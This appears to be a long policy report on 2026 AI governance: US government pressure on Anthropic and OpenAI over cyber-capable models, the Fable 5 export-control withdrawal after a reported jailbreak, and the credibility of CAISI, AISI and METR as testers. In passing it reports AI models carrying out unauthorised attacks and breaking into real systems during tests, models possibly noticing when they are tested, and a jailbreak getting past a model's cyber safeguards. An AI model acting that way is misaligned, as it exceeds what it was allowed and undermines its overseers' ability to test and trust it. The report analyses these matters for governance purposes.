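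On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

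Neither court had to decide whether a developer's rules are state action, but both rulings bear on the Warsaw firm's case. If the appeals court's decision stands, a developer that sells to federal agencies has more to fear from an official's displeasure, which makes it easier to argue that a phone call was coercive. Judge Lin's order would help with the question of finality. Hegseth had announced on social media that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, and the judge treated the post as a final agency action because he had worded it as a decision with immediate effect. An official therefore can't avoid review of an unmistakable order just by announcing it informally.

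The litigation also gives developers a reason to insist that their rules are private. Anthropic could bring a free speech claim against the government only because it was a private company speaking for itself. However, a user who wants published reasons and an appeal may have to argue that the company's rule is partly the government's.

### Why "not state action" does not settle legitimacy

When a court finds no state action, it decides that constitutional duties do not apply to the company, not that the company was entitled to make the rule. For example, in *Aga Khan*, Bingham thought the Jockey Club was doing work that the government might otherwise have had to do, but still held that public law did not cover it.

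A court can require even a private body to justify how it uses its power. In *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), the Jockey Club had refused Florence Nagle a trainer's licence because she was a woman. She had no contract with the club, and nobody claimed that it was part of the state. The Court of Appeal still let her case go ahead, because the club controlled who could work in the sport and had arguably used that control arbitrarily. The club gave her a licence before any trial. A security firm that could not compete without a restricted model might make a similar complaint if the developer arbitrarily refused it access, whether or not a government official had contacted the developer.

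The rules on standing also don't test whether an order is legitimate. Suppose a US agency ordered a developer to block a whole field of virology. A researcher in Boston could at least try to bring a constitutional claim, but one in Jakarta who received the same refusal from the same classifier almost certainly could not, even though the order would be no better justified towards her.

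## What happens when the government disagrees with the developer?

In 2026 the US government disagreed with Anthropic and OpenAI several times, mostly about models that can find and exploit software flaws. These disputes made it clearer who had the final say.

### The April objection to wider Mythos access

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it let about 50 organisations use the model to find flaws in their own systems under its Project Glasswing programme. It then planned to add about 70 more. The White House told the company it objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

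One of the White House's reasons for objecting was the risk of misuse. On the day Anthropic announced the programme, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model without permission. Each additional organisation could give intruders another way in. In a hypothetical example where each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an intruder reach the model, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 40% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. But the new organisations could also have used the model to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar, and the objection delayed those repairs.

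Officials also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model, including use by the National Security Agency (NSA). This is a large customer's complaint about service, unrelated to whether the model would be dangerous in the hands of an organisation such as a hospital. Raz thought an authority should act on reasons that apply to the people under it. A hospital has some interest in a well-equipped NSA, but it might reasonably think that repairing its own network mattered more.

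The White House had no specific legal power to stop the expansion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. The article accepts that private companies should not decide alone how such abilities spread, but objects that officials acted without a law or any concrete threshold.

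Anthropic gave way, so officials had the final say over who could use Mythos Preview, although no statute had given them that power. The blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent. His concern was that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation and tend to favour well-connected companies.

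### What Executive Order 14409 says

The White House was meanwhile drafting a more formal process. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cyber security on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up.

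Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation would leave companies worse off. They expected officials to still get involved in releases, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. When a serious cyber threat arrived, the White House would have to improvise under political pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

Trump signed the order on 2 June after all. According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the text was almost the same as a draft leaked in May. One difference may be how long the government gets for its early look at a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window, but the signed order allows up to 30 days.

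Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the process. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

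All of this is voluntary, and the order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. On paper, a developer could release a model on day 31 even if the NSA had objected to it the day before.

But the disclaimer limits only section 3, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so if officials ignored their own process, neither the developer nor its users could sue on the basis of the order.

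The order also gives security agencies the leading role and does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, is only one of several offices to consult. Because the benchmark measures cyber abilities, the order does not affect developers' biological and nuclear rules.

Anthropic had some influence on the approach, having worked with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies while they developed it. By Anthropic's account, this work lasted about ten weeks, up to the end of June, which would mean it began around the time of the Mythos dispute.

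### The framework that nobody published

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that they had met the deadline. That day the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

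The White House did not publish its framework for testing AI models. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

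Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the models would stay in high-security storage during the 30-day review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

The benchmark has to stay secret to be useful, like other test questions, but the government can reveal which office reviews a model and how a company can object. In September, sources close to the process told Axios that it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model, and how to define a covered model (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). A smaller company that the White House had not invited in August was in a worse position because it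 had no framework to read.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The hardest test came in June, before the framework existed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave only a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that used export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country, so the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig,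 called this an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak* (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 help with cyber security tasks it was supposed to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

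Anthropic cited the government testers in its defence. It said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that none had found a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had the most effective safeguards of any model yet deployed. It reported the testers' results together, so a reader can't tell what AISI had found or whether it would have agreed with the conclusion.

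Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the ban did little to keep these particular abilities away from anyone.

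Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that Commerce had not followed such a process.

### The administration's case

The administration blamed the company's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources said officials had told the company beforehand that they would treat Fable 5 as the first test of the order. Fox Business also reported a much more serious jailbreak than the one Anthropic described, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber capabilities of the more advanced model.

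A source close to Anthropic gave a different account of the same Friday. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

The administration had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and officials could not be sure that the jailbreak would stay narrow. If the jailbreak had unlocked most of Mythos 5's capabilities, waiting a weekend might have allowed a lot of damage, whereas losing Fable 5 for that long would have been a nuisance. The company had also spent two months warning the public about Mythos. The cyber security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product "as a munition", a government will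 eventually believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Girnus's remark raises the possibility that officials relied on a hazard judgment Anthropic had made and publicised, then drew a harsher conclusion from it than Anthropic did. That would reverse the usual worry, which is that developers borrow the government's authority.

But the case for a fast response supports a short pause much better than an 18-day one. It also doesn't explain why the ban depended on nationality. The ban stopped a hospital's security team in Manchester from using Fable 5, but would not have stopped an American criminal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the directive "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

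Anthropic's account of the technical dispute has more evidence behind it, because the company named the models that could do the same things, and others with the report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. Because the sources on both sides are anonymous, it is impossible to judge from them who was difficult on the phone.

Some observers saw the directive as another punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Commerce took no action on GPT-5.5, which supports their view, because Anthropic had found that the model could do the same work. But only two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, which suggests that they were also worried about powerful cyber models in general.

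### How the model came back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government, Amazon and others on a fix. It trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide got it back the next day.

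The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many.

This bargain is strange given Anthropic's explanation of its safeguards. Like the first biology classifier, Fable 5's cyber classifier blocked some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and this margin was larger than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had only got into the margin, where it produced routine defensive work that weaker models would also do. Blocking that work prevents very little harm if anyone can get it elsewhere, so even a small rise in false positives for users would be hard to justify. The stricter setting did, however, help Anthropic get its product back on the market.

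Officials may have seen a benefit that Anthropic did not, for example if they thought someone could extend the technique. They published no argument that would let outsiders check this. The programmers who no longer got answers had no way to raise an objection with either the company or the department.

This is the strongest example from 2026 of the state helping to shape a hazard rule through coercion. Anthropic trained the classifier while a federal order kept the model from its customers. An American programmer could argue that the restriction was state action because *Blum* treats coercion as a ground for holding the government responsible. She would still have to show that losing help with her code violated a constitutional right.

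Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards is the more revealing part, because those were the safeguards on the model that Commerce had banned. Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view. If it did so before 12 June, the department imposed the ban despite the opinion of its own experts. If it did so afterwards, the department had acted without waiting for them. (CAISI's position inside Commerce also bears on its independence, since its staff were assessing a product that their own secretary had restricted.)

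Either way, the testers' findings did not bind the officials who held power. AISI's work before the launch did not protect British users either, and nothing in the public record suggests that Commerce consulted AISI before cutting them off. The favourable results may have helped persuade officials to lift the ban, as one would expect from epistemic authority, but Commerce made the decisions to impose the ban and to restore access.

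Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Less than a month earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it created no new preclearance requirement. The two statements are legally compatible because Lutnick was using the older power over exports, but that distinction would have mattered little to a developer planning its next release.

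The episode also showed that there was no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same work. A shared scale might have helped the two sides argue on 12 June about the technique's severity rather than about who had returned whose calls. But the companies drafting the scale sell the products whose jailbreaks it would score, and a government would have little reason to adopt their cut-offs without checking them.

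### Who chooses the customers?

In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved users, according to Semafor, and OpenAI started with a small group of them. In July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that developers needed to be confident in their safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

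Later that month the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI had helped to find. CNBC's sources said the White House would also decide, under the programme, which companies could use new models, and that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part was "voluntary". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both accounts and presents the sources' account as more convincing.

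The June order only partly supports what the sources described. It directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, but gives it no role in choosing who may use a model. Another part of the order lets the government help select trusted partners in collaboration with developers. Requiring the government's explicit approval would go further, because a developer that collaborates on a list can still insist on including a particular partner.

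The official's reply may be accurate in the narrow sense that no published rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to submit a list. But a company that had seen Fable 5 become unavailable for 18 days would have had good reason to submit one anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every later model, and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests.

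That argument is persuasive about the pressure, but it doesn't prove that a refusal would have led to punishment. The best evidence would be a case in which officials rejected a partner and the developer admitted it anyway. No such case had come to light by early December. When officials objected to 70 organisations at once in April, Anthropic did not admit them.

Sacks, whose call had delayed the order in May, also disliked the result. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. Approving partner lists restricts only the customers of American companies, so it does less for security as foreign models catch up.

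### Was it governance by phone call?

Frazier and Rozenshtein published their critique on 26 May, so the rest of the year is a fair test of it. Their prediction of a hurried overreaction looks correct. Within three weeks, officials called Anthropic on a Friday and asked it to withdraw a model within 90 minutes, and a ban on all foreigners followed the same day.

They were less accurate about the remedy. They presented the order as a modest alternative to back channels, but it made no visible difference when Commerce issued the Fable 5 directive ten days after Trump signed it. June alone would be an unfair test, since the order was new and its framework was not due until August. But by autumn the framework was complete, and most of the public still could not learn how a model qualified or who reviewed it. Because those details are secret, the order offers some stability to the companies that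 have read them and very little to anyone else.

They also misjudged how far the administration would go. In May they wrote that voluntary arrangements were "the ceiling" of its policy on advanced AI, because it objected to the government having any settled role at all. The administration then imposed a compulsory ban, and its commerce secretary boasted of approving a model. The vetting procedure remained unsettled. In July, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" about how the White House vetted models (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

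Sacks's phone call delayed the order by 12 days, after which the president signed nearly the same text. The call may therefore have mattered less than the headline suggests.

A defender of informal dealings could reply that they are fast and discreet, which formal procedures rarely are. The last dispute of the year is the strongest support for that reply.

### The request to pause cryptography research

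Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal the results.

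Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google paused in November, and one of them said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei was less certain that all three had complied.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption methods that are based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the findings promptly, consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said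 they would not publish their methods.

The statement supported the NSA's advice but also argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. It did not mention a pause. If the reports are right, the companies were doing what the NSA had asked while publicly disagreeing with it.

Secrecy had advantages. A company that expected every private warning to become news might have waited longer to tell officials. The months of secrecy also gave the government time to prepare instructions for everyone who would have to replace their encryption. VandeHei calls the handling "smart, proactive thinking".

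A long pause is harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates apply to cryptography, and a Chinese laboratory kept working on it throughout, the pause would have erased about two-thirds of the American lead. Security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His objection is weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which might be enough to protect some important systems first.

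In April and June, officials objected to who could use a finished model. The autumn dispute began at an earlier stage, with officials asking companies not to find certain things out. Users will also be affected, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers normally test a system by trying to break it, so an honest researcher's request can look just like an attacker's. Neither company has said which requests it will allow, or whether the NSA will help decide.

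Altman said on a podcast that officials had "correctly" claimed the right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". But he also called encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government's interest in it is so strong. His concession therefore doesn't obviously extend to the choice of OpenAI's customers.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, officials have had the final say over releases that outsiders never heard about, and the White House's assurance in July that it does not approve releases was at best incomplete.

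The NSA has shown AI companies proposals that go further, according to Geo News. They would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. American developers employ many foreign experts, some of whom could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA means these proposals as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The June order disclaims any power to license the development of models, so officials would need to find another basis for a compulsory rule. A company could challenge a formal requirement in court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's designation, but it would have much less to challenge if the NSA only made another request.

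## Are the institutes' verdicts trustworthy, and are they trusted?

The public learned from Anthropic that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often CAISI would have given the same praise to bad safeguards.

As an invented example, suppose half of all safeguards are adequate, and a tester approves 90% of the adequate ones and 30% of the inadequate ones. The tester's approval should then raise a reader's confidence that a safeguard is adequate from 50% to 75%. If the tester is under pressure to please and approves 80% of the inadequate ones, approval should raise that confidence only to 53%. An honest tester who lacks the time or skill to find faults would be just as uninformative.

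Readers can't see these percentages, so they have to judge by the tester's independence, its competence, and how much it publishes that others can check.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

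That reason should have expired in August, when agencies finished the framework for carrying out the order. But in November, the Associated Press report that ABC News carried said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI still drafts guidance, including its document on measuring uplift, but the public no longer gets its findings about particular models. (The White House has not published the framework either, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.)

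The pause drew criticism from the president's own party. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing its reports (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His main concern was competition with China, and in his letter he praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. Readers outside the United States might want to see the methods behind such comparisons, since CAISI's mission includes helping American AI win customers abroad.

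During the pause, developers could still report what CAISI had told them. Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for safeguards that the company had built after the pause began, so outsiders had only the company's account of the verdict. Companies have a reason to repeat praise and leave out criticism. Even if Anthropic reported CAISI's view fairly, readers could not confirm it.

### Who runs CAISI?

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in the spring, and Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was also acting director of CAISI.

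The White House was also taking a larger part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it. Budd addressed his June letter to both men. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

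In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions about cyber security and biological weapons, or that findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry. The AP gave no example of a changed finding, but an informal arrangement makes such changes harder to detect because there may be no document showing who was allowed to make them.

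Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, because its budget is only $10 million a year. The argument about prominence also has some force, since CAISI's researchers might have prevented a mistake if they had been closer to the officials who banned Fable 5 in June.

But closeness to the White House would make CAISI more useful to officials, who want an adviser that understands the administration's aims. CAISI could then gain influence over decisions even as its endorsement became less informative to the public, who want a tester whose findings don't depend on those aims.

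OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That suggests OpenAI finds the testing useful, although a company may also have its own reasons to prefer a voluntary federal tester to a regulator.

CAISI's competence is hard to judge now that it has stopped publishing. It found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and it can draw on classified knowledge that no private tester has. But it has little money and no settled leadership, so it probably can't examine many models in depth.

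### What does AISI have to lose?

AISI is in a stronger position than CAISI, with about eight times the budget and regular publications. It also serves as the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. This role suggests that researchers abroad take it seriously.

AISI has also published information that made it look bad, such as its August disclosure of the cyber test that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the model in that test was Claude Mythos 5. The incident counts against AISI's competence at containing dangerous tests, but AISI's willingness to report its own failures makes its reports of others' failures easier to believe.

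AISI's main weakness is that it depends on developers for access to their models. If a harsh report might lead a developer to withhold its next model, even testers who care only about safety have a reason to soften the wording, because they can't find faults in a model they never see. A medicines regulator doesn't have this problem, because a drug company that dislikes its last decision still needs the regulator's approval to sell the next drug.

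The record so far is mixed. OpenAI kept cooperating after AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in September, and AISI went on to test a later Astra model. But Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, a month after AISI disclosed the incident involving Mythos 5. The timing doesn't prove that the disclosure led Anthropic to leave AISI out. Still, other developers will have noticed that Anthropic broke no rule by doing so.

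AISI's place in government is another concern. Since July it has belonged to a ministry that is also responsible for business, so the minister who oversees its tests also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has the same problem.

People also move between the institutes and the industry. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

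Some overlap in staff between the institutes and developers is unavoidable, because most people who know how to test the best models learned it by working on them. This probably does little damage to measurements, since former colleagues and outsiders are unlikely to disagree about whether a model finished six attempts out of ten. The risk is greater for questions of judgment, such as how much legitimate virology work is worth blocking to stop one attacker. People from the same few companies may share assumptions without noticing, and someone who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason not to challenge those assumptions.

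### What could METR verify at Anthropic?

METR, the non-profit that tests models for developers, recently reviewed a company's whole argument that its models are safe enough, whereas AISI's published results on named commercial models in 2026 are mostly measurements. METR's reviews concern the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes or speed up AI research, so they aren't directly relevant to biology or cyber rules. But they show what an outside reviewer can learn when the company sets the terms.

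Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models. Its August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on the internal version of that report. The METR researchers called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence and compare the internal version with the public one, but they couldn't inspect Anthropic's systems to check that the evidence was accurate.

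Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave the company's safeguards and training much less credit, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version only made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to be wary of any safety case that outsiders know only from its published summary.

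Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After its feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved one part of their method, but they didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR's access has varied over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers much more access, letting them use internal systems on the same terms as employees.

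On 5 November, METR published the first results of a high-access assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that might help competitors move faster.

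METR therefore published its October review in full, having seen little, but could publish much less of its evidence in November, when it had seen a lot. Its November conclusions are probably better founded, but readers have to take more of them on trust. The agreement did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust. Neither AISI nor CAISI routinely discloses this about its reports on developers' models.

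Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trust of this kind is a poor foundation. She says nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her argument is persuasive for the redacted evidence, because METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different conclusion. It is weaker for a standard cyber test, where it is fairly clear whether the model took over the network.

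A harsher critic, SE Gyges, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would usually be barred from auditing the company. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

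Gyges is right about authority, and AISI is in the same position. METR's reviews are some evidence that it is independent, since it criticised Anthropic's monitoring and disputed the company's view of the threshold. But friends can still disagree in public, and the ties might keep METR from thinking of some criticisms.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

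Longer access matters because some faults don't appear in a short test. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier meant to stop chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed at the time. A tester who spends two weeks with a model before release may find ways to fool a classifier, but is poorly placed to notice if it stops covering something six months later.

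Every tester is limited by time and by the difficulty of testing. When METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before its release in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks. These were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Government testers face the same difficulties, whatever their budgets.

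### What has to stay secret?

Government testers have better reasons for secrecy than Anthropic's wish to protect its lead. Those reasons, and how long they last, differ between biology and cyber security.

In biology, a detailed report could be dangerous in itself. If AISI published the questions that a model answered well and the correct answers, it would give readers the practical knowledge that beginners lack. An attacker could learn even from the questions alone which steps are hard and worth asking about. This information doesn't become safe after a few months, because nobody can patch human vulnerability to a virus the way an engineer patches software.

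A software flaw mostly stops being dangerous once its owner fixes it. Security researchers often tell the owner first and publish later, commonly after about 90 days. A method of getting past a model's safeguards can be handled the same way if the developer can block it. Most cyber findings could therefore be published eventually, although there will be exceptions because some methods work on many models and some flaws remain in old equipment for years.

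Neither reason covers everything the testers withhold. AISI could name the models in its biology results without giving anyone a recipe. It has one good security reason not to, which is that attackers would target the model with the weakest safeguards. That reason mostly disappears once the developer fixes the problem or withdraws the model.

For each test, the institutes could publish:

- which version of the model they examined, when, and for how long;
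- whether they could switch off the safeguards, fine-tune the model, and test the final product;
- how many serious problems they found and how many the developer fixed;
- how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked, if they measured it;
- whether the developer or a minister asked for changes to the report, and whether any conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see.

None of this would help someone grow a virus. Some of it would embarrass developers, and while testing is voluntary, that might make them less willing to take part.

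### Whom do people trust to judge AI safety?

Polls have mostly asked about governments, regulators and companies in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people trust AISI and CAISI.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations on it. It also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power AISI does not have. The survey suggests strong support for a public body that could overrule a company, and people who assume AISI can do this may trust it for the wrong reason.

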